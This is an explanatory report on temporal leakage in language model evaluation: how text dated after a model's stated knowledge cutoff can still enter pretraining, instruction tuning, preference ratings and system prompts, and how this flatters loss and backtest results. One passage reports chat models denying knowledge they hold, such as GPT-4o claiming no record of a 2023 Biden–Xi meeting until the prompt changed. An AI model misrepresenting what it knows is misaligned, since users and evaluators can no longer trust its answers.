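# Temporal leakage in evaluating language models on text dated after their knowledge cutoff

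## Why models are tested on text newer than their training data

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and developers train it on a very large collection of documents. To test how it handles text it has not trained on, evaluators often choose documents written after its knowledge cutoff, the date the developer gives for the end of its training data. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after that date reaches the model through training anyway. The test then partly measures what the model retained from training, and the result usually looks better than it should.

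### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character, depending on the tokenizer, which splits the text. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, write the model's estimate as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of the nth token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that come next in the training text get higher probabilities.

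Cross-entropy loss scores these probabilities on a given text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator feeds in "I really like", looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate", and does the same for the other tokens. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

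loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures rank models the same way on the same tokens. Lower is better for both. The table gives a worked example using Raschka's sentence and invented probabilities for two models, one that trained on the sentence and one that didn't. Each word is treated as one token, and only the three words after "I" are scored.

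| Next token | Probability, sentence new to the model | −ln | Probability after training on the sentence | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **1.46** | | **0.54** |
| **Perplexity** | | **4.3** | | **1.7** |

A model that spread its probability evenly over 4.3 candidates at every step would have a perplexity of 4.3. Most of the drop in the second case comes from one surprising word. This is typical of the effect that training on a specific text can have, because common words are already easy to predict and the improvement comes from names, numbers and unusual phrases.

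Loss figures are hard to compare between model families because different tokenizers and data sets yield different scores. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) counts this among the obvious problems with the measure. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses bits per character, which is calculated by adding up the negative log probabilities over the whole text and dividing by its length in characters. Because the result is not divided by the number of tokens, it corrects for differences between tokenizers, but not for differences in training data.

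Perplexity has recently gained some importance in policy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss record and proposed perplexity as a common measure for developers and a basis for shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. If companies are to slow down or speed up development based on a model's loss, it matters a good deal whether the model was trained on the test text.

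"Loss" can also refer more broadly to errors in tasks other than next-token prediction. For example, an evaluator may ask a model whether a share price will rise after a piece of news, then score the forecast against what happened. Leakage can distort both kinds of loss.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in several stages, and new text can enter the training data at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus. Some developers then continue this training on newer or more specialised text, which is called continued pretraining. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable answers to teach the model to follow instructions instead of just continuing a passage. In preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement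 learning from verifiable rewards uses tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

Both pretraining and tuning data can leak. Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. This seems roughly right, but tuning examples are also text, and they often postdate the pretraining corpus. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, therefore define the training data as every string used at any stage.

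Which training stages matter depends on what the evaluator tests. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A test of a finished chat model measures the combined effect of everything its developer did to it.

### Why a date stands in for "not trained on"

Evaluators usually want to measure out-of-sample loss, which is the loss on text that the model did not train on. The most direct way is to deliberately keep some text out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this for its published record, scoring 13 models on one fixed held-out dataset drawn from its own codebase. OpenAI controls both the test and the training corpus, so it can at least try to keep them separate.

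Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a model was trained on the text used to test it, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Where researchers have looked, they have often found well-known test sets in the data. Ludwig and his co-authors checked whether this is also true of the texts economists use. They sampled 10,000 financial news headlines from 2019, gave the first half of each to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and asked for the rest. The model completed 60 headlines exactly. In a similar test with 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, it completed 344 exactly.

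These counts are rough. A good model can sometimes guess the end of a formulaic headline it never trained on, which makes the count too high. Training on a text can also help a model that still can't recite it, which makes the count too low, probably by much more. Exact reproduction is still better evidence than accuracy that a model trained on a text. For example, GPT-4o's 91.2% accuracy in predicting whether bills passed the House doesn't show that it recalled the outcomes, because only 7.4% of the sampled bills passed and answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6%.

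A document's date is an attractive substitute for inspecting the training data, because nobody can train a model on a document that does not yet exist. An evaluator can pick post-cutoff documents, meaning texts actually written after the model's stated cutoff, without the developer's cooperation or access to the corpus.

The argument is strongest for models with published weights, the fixed numbers that make up a trained model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend testing such a model on documents published after its weights were, because those documents cannot have shaped the weights. A stated knowledge cutoff, written τ in later formulas, is weaker evidence because it is the developer's description of the data, which can be wrong or incomplete. It also falls some months before release. Even an accurate description may need more than one date. For Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in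 2023, the pretraining data ended in September 2022 and the tuning data in July 2023. When a developer serves a closed model over the internet and may keep adjusting it, the evaluator has no fixed set of weights to assign a date to.

### Loss after the cutoff, and backtests before it

Two quite different evaluations rest on dates.

One kind of test measures loss on documents dated after the cutoff. FreshBench, built by Zhu and colleagues, does this with text from sources including BBC news, Wikipedia and the preprint server arXiv. They measured each model's loss in bits per character and compared the results 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after its release with a baseline from the six months before. The models tended to do worse on newer BBC text but stayed fairly level on Wikipedia. The benchmark also includes forecasting questions about events whose outcomes weren't yet known when the model was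 released. Zhu and colleagues treat the release date as the cutoff, which is more cautious than using the developer's stated cutoff, and they rely on it to exclude leakage.

The second evaluation is a backtest, in which the evaluator asks a model to predict, as of some past date, an outcome that is already known. Backtests are popular in finance because the historical record is long and the period since any model's cutoff is short. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a headline from 28 July 2020 about the camera company Kodak, whose shares had tripled on news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. The model must say whether the headline is good or bad for the stock in the short term. The next day, a major outlet reported that the shares had risen so fast that they set off 20 trading halts. A model trained on both articles can answer "good" by recalling the outcome, and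 the evaluator will mistake this for a successful prediction.

Economists call this lookahead bias. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) defines it precisely by splitting an outcome into the part that was predictable from the information available at the time and an unpredictable remainder, ε. A forecast based only on that information cannot correlate with ε, so if a model's forecasts do, the model is using later information.

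In their best-known test, Sarkar and Vafa gave the chat version of Llama 2, now an old model, the opening of each of 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019. They told it to consider only information available up to the call and asked for the company's likely risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the disease had not been named when the calls took place. Without the instruction to ignore later information, the figure was 12.2%, so the instruction reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

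Less obvious leakage may matter more. When the two researchers repeated the exercise with calls from 2018, asking about risks in 2019, 2.2% of the answers contained "pandemic" or "disease outbreak", compared with 8.0% for 2020. Most of those 2020 answers also named COVID-19, which makes the leakage easy to spot. With "supply chain" added to the search terms, the shares were 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020, and an answer that warned only of supply chain trouble could be mistaken for prudent analysis. An anachronism such as "COVID-19" proves that the model used later information, but leakage can also occur without one, and the 6.8% does not measure how much leakage would improve a forecast of share prices.

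Sarkar and Vafa came closer to answering that last question by using elections. They gave the base version of Llama 2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in US House races from 2014 to 2022. The model picked the winner 70–80% of the time, even in races so close that political scientists consider them toss-ups. The result deserves some caution because the biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, and any that an editor had updated after the vote could have revealed the winner in the prompt.

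Leakage can be harder to notice in a post-cutoff test than in a backtest. Someone who backtests an ordinary model knows that its training data extend past the date of the question, so they expect lookahead bias and are only unsure of its size. The bias can remain even if the corpus lacks the particular headline, because the next day's coverage is enough to reveal what happened. In a post-cutoff test, the evaluator believes that the training data and the test period don't overlap. If that belief is false, the output may not show it. No anachronism appears, because the text and the leaked information come from the same period, and the loss is only somewhat lower than it should be.

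Sarkar and Vafa advise researchers to report results from before and after the cutoff separately, but warn against reading too much into the gap. Share returns may have been harder to predict in the later period, or the later sample may be too small to support a conclusion. Equal scores do not rule out bias in the earlier results either, because the later period may have been easier to predict. The comparison also depends on the later period being free of leakage.

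### A headline dated two months after the cutoff

In this report's running example, a developer states that a model's knowledge cutoff is 31 May. An evaluator collects financial headlines from after that date to measure the model's loss on new text. One headline, dated 31 July, reports that a bank earned 94 cents a share against an estimate of 97 cents. It appears that the model cannot have trained on this headline.

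The model may still have seen the test text during training. The stated cutoff may describe only the pretraining corpus, or describe it inaccurately, and the developer may have continued training the model on newer text into the autumn.

If the model trained on some of the test documents, the measured loss, which is the average over the documents the evaluator chose, will be lower than the model's loss on new text. In the table's invented figures, the model's loss is 1.46 on a new headline and 0.54 on one it has trained on. With 100 new headlines, the measured loss is 1.46. If ten of the 100 were in the training data, it falls to 1.37, and the evaluator overestimates how well the model predicts new text.

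Whether the leak matters depends on the target loss, which is this model's average loss over the whole population of documents that the evaluator wants 1.37 to describe. If that population is next year's headlines, none of which the model can have trained on, 1.37 is wrong. If the population is all the headlines from June and July, including leaked ones, then 1.37 is about right, provided that one in ten of those headlines was also in the training data and the evaluator drew the 100 at random.

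## What a cutoff date means, and how later text enters pretraining

A model with a cutoff of 31 May could have trained on a headline from 31 July, depending on what the cutoff date describes. The stated cutoff is the date in the developer's documentation. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. The effective cutoff, a term from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), is the date at which the model's knowledge of a given source or topic measurably declines. The release date is the day the developer publishes the model. For a model whose weights stay fixed, only the release date is a hard upper limit on the dates of its training text.

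### How developers state their cutoffs

Developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn evaluators against using the same date to separate training data from test data, because developers don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some developers, including Mistral, gave no explicit date.

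As of 2026, OpenAI states its models' cutoffs to the day but does not define what a cutoff means. Its *Compare models* page lists 18 May and 1 June 2026 for its two latest models, and its developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026 for that slightly older model. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires from OpenAI, puts the end of the company's web crawling at approximately May 2026 and the latest collection of any training data at 6 August, more than three months after the stated cutoff. The model went on the European market on 3 September.

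The August date records when OpenAI obtained the data. Text obtained then can be decades old, so the date doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra trained on text written that summer. The latest additions may also be examples that OpenAI's contractors wrote for tuning, because the summary covers every stage of training. Still, OpenAI's disclosure doesn't support treating everything written since 1 May as new to the model.

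Anthropic distinguishes two dates. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of training data. In Anthropic's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January 2025 and July 2025. An evaluator needs the training data cutoff, but some of the company's pages show only one date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025, the reliable cutoff, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025. An evaluator who used the February date would count five months of training text as new.

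The two dates coincide for some newer models, but some training data may still be later than the listed date. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 for both. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the EU disclosure for that model, reports that the company's crawler ran until July 2026 and that some data arrived as late as that month.

Google's wording shows most openly that one cutoff date can't describe a whole model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but adds that the model's knowledge of some domains may end in January 2025, fourteen months earlier. On the EU form for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) answers the question about the latest data collection with the knowledge cutoff, January 2025, and adds, "We may periodically update models after this date."

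These EU summaries could eventually give evaluators a better date than the cutoff. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must publish one by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the developer trains the model further on data that change the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. So far, though, the summaries are imprecise. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the one for GPT-5.5 and found that it doesn't give an exact date for the latest data or state whether OpenAI kept training the model on new data afterwards.

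### Asking the model

A model asked for its own cutoff date may give one years earlier than the date its developer states. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 models for their cutoff dates and compared their answers with the developers' dates. Wherever the developer had stated a date, the model gave that date or an earlier one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, although OpenAI states mid-2024. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, although its stated cutoff is August 2023.

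A model cannot look up its training data, so when asked for its cutoff, it gives the date that its training made most likely. That date may come from tuning or from text about other models. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and several unrelated models in the comparison also give that date. They may have learned it from the many ChatGPT transcripts online. Too early a date makes leakage easier to miss, because more of the training text looks new.

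### Measuring the effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues looked for a way to determine, without inspecting the training data, when a model's knowledge of a particular source ends. They downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, averaged the results for each month after dropping outliers, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between models. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. News articles don't come in monthly versions, so they used 500 *New York Times* articles per month, from January 2016 to July 2020, and looked for the point where perplexity starts to rise.

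The method worked well on three older model families trained on the Pile, an open collection of text. Perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. For newspaper articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web pages end.

For newer models, the effective cutoff did not match the date of the Wikipedia copy in the corpus. The RedPajama corpus includes a copy from March 2023, yet the RedPajama model that Cheng and colleagues examined most closely predicted versions from mid-2019 best. When they searched the corpus, over 80% of the Wikipedia articles they found were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI and Anthropic still list among their sources in 2026. Each new release contains a good deal of old text. A comparison of two versions of the Pythia model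 supports the explanation that these older copies make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, contains its 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. When Pythia's developers removed the duplicates and trained again, the effective cutoff moved to an earlier date because the older copies from Common Crawl now made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

This mismatch is entirely towards older text, so it is not evidence of leakage. The method can't detect a small share of articles from after the stated cutoff, because the minimum falls where most of the training text lies and those articles would barely move it. Researchers also need the model's token probabilities, so they can't use the method on many closed models.

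LLMLagBench avoids that last restriction by asking models questions. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They selected 1,713 by hand, about seven per week, whose answers were hard to predict before the news broke, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. Each model tested answers every question but may write "I don't know". Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

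Ordered by event date, the scores form a noisy series. The PELT algorithm cuts this series into segments with different averages. Every extra cut improves the fit, so PELT keeps only the cuts that improve it by more than a per-cut penalty. The number of cuts is not fixed in advance, so a model can have several partial cutoffs. The table shows six of the 35 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with the dates Pęzik and colleagues list.

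| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Detected | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Aug 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sept 2023 | Dec 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | May 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | Aug 2025 |
| Grok-3 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Dec 2024 | Feb 2025 |
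| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | Sept 2021 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2021, Apr 2022 | Nov 2022 (first version) |

Claude Sonnet 4 has two breaks in its average score, which is 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text. That could be right, but in their results 12 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023. It would be odd if nine companies had all ended a training phase in the same month. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web pages that all these companies crawl, would explain the coincidence more simply.

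Most detected dates fall before the stated cutoffs, but the exceptions matter more for leakage. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a second break in April 2022, seven months after its stated cutoff, so the model apparently still answered some questions about events between those dates. OpenAI released the tested version in January 2024 and could have added later text during tuning. Grok-3's break comes only a few weeks after its stated cutoff, and that gap may be noise.

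The benchmark would miss a small leak. Pęzik and colleagues also tested PLLuM, a Polish model made by continuing the pretraining of Mistral Small 3.2. It got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff (7.9%). The researchers attributed these to lucky guesses and scoring errors, and they are probably right. But a model that had trained on one story in thirteen would score about the same, and a leak not much larger distorted the measured loss in the earlier example with 100 headlines.

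### Thin knowledge and denials

Knowledge usually fades out before a cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. First come the news reports, then follow-ups, encyclopedia entries, court rulings and passing mentions in articles about something else. If a developer stops collecting text on 31 May, the corpus has years of writing about an election held three years earlier and three days of writing about a merger announced on 28 May. Crawlers also need time to reach new pages, and much of what they bring back is old. Anthropic's two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 put this thin stretch at six months. (A model with fresh training data also has a fair advantage on the news of the following weeks, which can look like leakage.)

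Any text from after the cutoff will be even sparser. A few pages from July may not enable a model to answer questions about July, but they can lower its loss on those same pages or on copies of them. A model's failure to answer questions about July therefore doesn't show that its training data contained no text from July.

A chat model may also decline questions it could answer, because developers tune chat models to decline those about events after the stated cutoff. GPT-4o declined 99% of the LLMLagBench questions about events after its detected cutoff at the end of October 2023. The detected cutoff matches OpenAI's almost exactly, but it may only show where the model starts declining questions. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately for this reason.

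Paleka and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's question, which told the model that its cutoff was November 2023. This time it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The meeting took place after the model's stated cutoff of October, and so did the US government's announcement of it on 8 November.

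This is weak evidence of leakage. Paleka and colleagues note that the press was already discussing a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date. The example is much better evidence about denials, since the same weights produced both answers and only the date in the prompt differed. Loss measurements avoid the problem of denials because they involve no question that the model could decline to answer.

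### The release date as a limit

For FreshBench, Zhu and colleagues chose the model's release date, which is the safest of the four as long as it belongs to the exact version under test. The LLMLagBench comparison lists 27 December 2024 as the release date of DeepSeek-V3-0324, but that is when DeepSeek released the first V3 model. The 0324 version followed in March 2025, and DeepSeek could have trained it on three more months of text.

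An evaluator using a closed model also depends on the developer to keep the weights fixed under a given version name. Paleka and colleagues think the vast majority of developers do this.

Facts from after the cutoff can still reach a hosted model through its system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about US export controls on two other Anthropic models in June 2026. The passage states that these events fall after the training cutoff and that the model's only information about them comes from this notice. A later version of the prompt, dated 9 November (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026), names a model that did not exist when Opus 5 came out in July. These additions do not change the model's weights. Anthropic uses the prompts in its own apps, so an evaluator can avoid them by testing the model through the API.

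Using only text dated after a model's release leaves little to test on when the model is new. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff instead, but they also observe that developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so the two rules may end up the same. They already have for some models, such as Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July 2026 with a stated cutoff in May. A three-month buffer would run past its release.

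### How later text gets into the corpus

A developer who wants the corpus to end on 31 May has to date every document. A web page usually has two candidate dates, the time the crawler downloaded it and the publication date on the page. The download time is a safe upper limit because the text must have existed when the crawler fetched it. If the developer uses only crawls from before the cutoff, wrong publication dates cannot let in later text.

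Later text can enter pretraining when a developer keeps crawling past the cutoff and sorts the newer pages by publication date. The EU summaries show that crawling continued about one month past the stated cutoff for GPT-6 Astra and about two months past it for Claude Opus 5. Neither company describes how it dates pages, so it's unclear whether any later text got in.

Some dates are wrong. Part of the corpus for Claude Opus 5 comes from physical texts that Anthropic acquired, and someone who scans a new edition of an old book may record the original year of publication even though the foreword is recent. Web pages can also give false dates. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a page that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023 but has a last-update date in 2020.

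More often the date is right for the first version of a page but wrong for its current text. El Lahib and colleagues describe a missile database that went online in 2017 and whose editors kept adding launches until 2023. On another page, an article from 2016 had not changed, but a box of related stories beside it reported a missile launch from December 2023. Numbers change in the same way. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases now hold only the revised figures, filed under the original years. In the running example, the bank may have put up a page for investors in March and added its July results later. A filter that uses the March date would keep the page, including the July figure of 94 cents a share.

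El Lahib and colleagues measured how common such pages are in web search results, not in training data. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, ran 10 to 20 Google searches for each, and restricted the results to pages from before the day the question opened, which left 38,879 pages. A language model graded each page from 0, for no relevant information from after that day, to 4, for a page that gives the answer. Two people also graded 134 of the pages. They agreed with the model on 76%, and most disagreements were by one grade.

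For 71% of the questions, the search returned at least one page with major information from after the date, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer. These figures are high partly because the search returned about 100 pages per question. The per-page rates, 3.1% and 1.2%, are a better guide to what a date filter would let into a corpus. Pages with any later text, relevant or not, were far more common. They made up more than 46% of the results for questions from 2021 and 2022 but 26.6% for questions from 2025, because older pages have had more time to change.

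To find out how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B forecast the outcomes with different sets of pages and compared the Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with only clean pages, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with pages of grades 3 and 4. The test covered 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all chosen because at least one page gave the answer, so the difference shows the effect of a leak when there is one but overstates the effect on an average question.

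Here the later text leaked through retrieval into the model's prompt and did not change its weights, so the two Brier scores do not measure how much leaked pretraining text would help. The page dates would also fail for pretraining, because a developer who filtered a recent crawl by them would let the same kinds of pages into the corpus.

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake with the test documents by treating the date a page was crawled as the date it was written. Cheng and colleagues found that a crawl from 2023 often contains Wikipedia versions going back to 2016, and a July crawl used to collect new headlines will likewise include articles from previous years. The model may have legitimately trained on these pre-cutoff articles, but they lower the measured loss in the same way as leaked documents.

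Later text can also enter pretraining through copies on other websites. Developers remove duplicates by looking for identical or nearly identical text, but they can miss copies with small differences. In the corpus of the FalconRW models, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a passage from Wikipedia's article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other sites had copied the articles. In RedPajama, even exact duplicates survived. A developer who excludes everything a news agency published after May can therefore still include the agency's July stories from websites that reprint them with a wrong date. This is a particular risk for financial headlines, because so many sites carry them. Most of the copies that Cheng and colleagues traced were old, so their work doesn't show that later copies commonly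 survive.

Continued pretraining can add newer text to a model even when every document is dated correctly, and the documentation may still show the original cutoff. Google reserves the right to do something like this in its statement about updates to the Gemini 3 Pro family. The uneven cutoff of Gemini 3.8 Flash would also fit a model from early 2025 that Google later trained on newer text in some domains, though Google does not explain why the cutoff is uneven. Other organisations can also continue training a model whose weights are published, as PLLuM's developers did with a Mistral model. An evaluator who looked up the original Mistral model's cutoff would then have the wrong date for PLLuM.

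If the developer in the running example adds the summer's financial news to the training data in October, the data will include the bank's headline with its correct date of 31 July.

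## How later text enters instruction tuning and other late stages

Even if the developer in the running example adds nothing to the pretraining corpus after 31 May, the bank's July headline can still reach the model through tuning. Developers produce much of their tuning data after pretraining, using people and models with information about later events. The evidence for this leakage is good for some routes and limited for others.

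### Examples written by people

Developers pay annotators to write requests and suitable answers. An annotator working in September might copy a recent headline into a request and summarize it in the answer, which would put the headline into the training data.

Llama 2's tuning data ran ten months past its pretraining data. It included over one million new human-annotated examples, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama 2 7b*, which reproduces Meta's description of the model. It is unclear how much the model learned about those ten months, because "annotated" can refer to ratings as well as written answers, and many tuning tasks, such as rewriting a paragraph, need no recent knowledge.

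### Examples written by a newer model

Developers also use other models, called teachers, to write the answers. A teacher with a later cutoff than the model being trained, the student, can pass on facts from after the student's cutoff. For example, when asked for a company that missed its earnings estimate, the teacher might name a bank that did so after the student's cutoff.

The use of newer teacher models is well documented, but the best evidence that they cause leakage concerns style. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a model pretrained on text from before 1931. They first tuned it on requests and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers during preference training, and finally trained it on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning,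 an earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. Talkie also knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, but Levine and colleagues attribute that to their pretraining filter.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, argue that removing later facts from a teacher's answers is not enough, because the answers still contain modern vocabulary and phrasing. When tuning their model, TypewriterLM, they accepted an answer only if every word appeared in a source passage from before 1913 or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Numbers also had to come from the passage. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, apply a similar rule to twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, turns documents from each year into questions and answers,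 and a script discards any pair that breaks the rule.

Yan and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the remaining pairs contain no information from outside the source document. The rule limits which words the teacher uses but not how it combines them. Given a 2015 article about whether Britain will vote to leave the European Union, a 2026 teacher could write "Britain will vote to leave" using only words from the article. A teacher that follows its instructions would rarely do this, but the script would not catch it.

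Style matters more when the gap between a model's cutoff and the later text is longer. Modern phrasing is a serious problem for a model with a 1913 cutoff, but English hardly changes in two months, so later facts are the main concern for a current model.

### Ratings and rewards

In preference training, raters usually compare two answers from the model. Suppose one answer states that a bank beat its July estimate and the other states that it missed. A rater who remembers that the bank missed picks the second, and training makes that answer more likely, even if the training data contains no news report of the result.

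Paleka and colleagues expect such data to leak a small amount of information about later events. They don't measure the leak, so it remains only a possibility, but their guess seems reasonable. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and many choices depend on tone or clarity. But over a million ratings, even rare hints about the news could add up.

Reinforcement learning can reveal outcomes more directly. To improve a model's forecasts, a developer might ask it in October whether the bank would beat its July estimate, and reward the correct answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that the answer to one such question can also reveal the answer to another. A model that has already trained on who won an election has learned something about who won the primaries. Training on the questions in chronological order avoids this, but it still doesn't reproduce the task of forecasting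 further ahead. Researchers, at least, have used rewards based on later documents, as in the example at the end of this section.

Tasks that contain no news can also cause leakage if a developer takes them from a recent test. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) treats leakage during reinforcement learning as a separate problem from leakage in pretraining. Pretraining trains a model to reproduce text and reinforcement learning trains it to earn a reward, so the two probably leave different traces. The researchers simulated the problem by adding half of a test set to the reinforcement learning data. Their detector worked better on questions whose perplexity showed little sign of exposure in pretraining. An evaluator who looks only for unusually low perplexity may therefore miss a question that leaked during reinforcement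 learning.

### Conversations and silent updates

Some instruction-tuning data comes from conversations between users and chatbots. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) lists WildChat, a collection of user requests and assistant responses, as an instruction-tuning dataset. Users often paste news articles into their chats, so the tuning data can contain the exact text of a headline without its publication date. An evaluator who sends 100 new headlines to a hosted model also gives them to its developer.

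Evaluators usually don't know whether a particular hosted model was trained on its users' recent chats. Practices differ between companies and models. For example, Meta left its user data out of both pretraining and fine-tuning for Llama 2.

A developer could also continue training a hosted model without changing its name, but this remains only a possibility. Pęzik and colleagues found a late break in GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge, but this is not evidence of a silent update, because OpenAI released the tested version under its own dated name.

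### Facts in the system prompt

A system prompt can contain facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the notice about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt. These facts are part of the model's input, not its training data, so the model's use of them is not temporal leakage.

If the prompt stays in place during a test, it can still lower the measured loss as leakage does, because including the bank's results makes the headline easier to predict. The fact could also enter the weights if the developer later trained on conversations in which the model had repeated it.

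### When an example was written and what it contains

A tuning example has a writing date, when it was written, and a content date, the date of the most recent knowledge it contains. These dates are nearly the same for a news report but can be many years apart for tuning data. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated the tuning examples for the 2013 DatedGPT model in 2026, using documents that a crawler had collected by the end of 2013.

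He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, define a model's tuning set as all examples dated no later than its cutoff, but don't specify whether an example's date is when it was written or the period its content reflects. The more than 425,000 examples used to tune their 1999 model come from three collections published in the 2020s, one of them generated by GPT-3, so the tuning set would be nearly empty if they meant the writing date. In practice, they screened for content, using GPT-4.1 to reject examples that contained anything unavailable or irrelevant before 2000.

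Screening for content is enough for some examples written after the cutoff. Suppose someone wrote this arithmetic exercise in 2024: "A pencil costs 12 cents. How much do seven pencils cost?" A pupil in 1999 could have had the same homework. If the evaluator tests a model with a 1999 cutoff on later news headlines, the exercise is harmless, and rejecting it because of its writing date would waste a good example.

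It matters when a mathematics exercise in the tuning set was written if the evaluator tests the model on exercises from 2024, because that exercise could be among them. One research group infers from a screen of the tuning set's content that the set contains no test document dated after the cutoff. That doesn't follow, because a document written in 2024 may contain only what people already knew in 1999.

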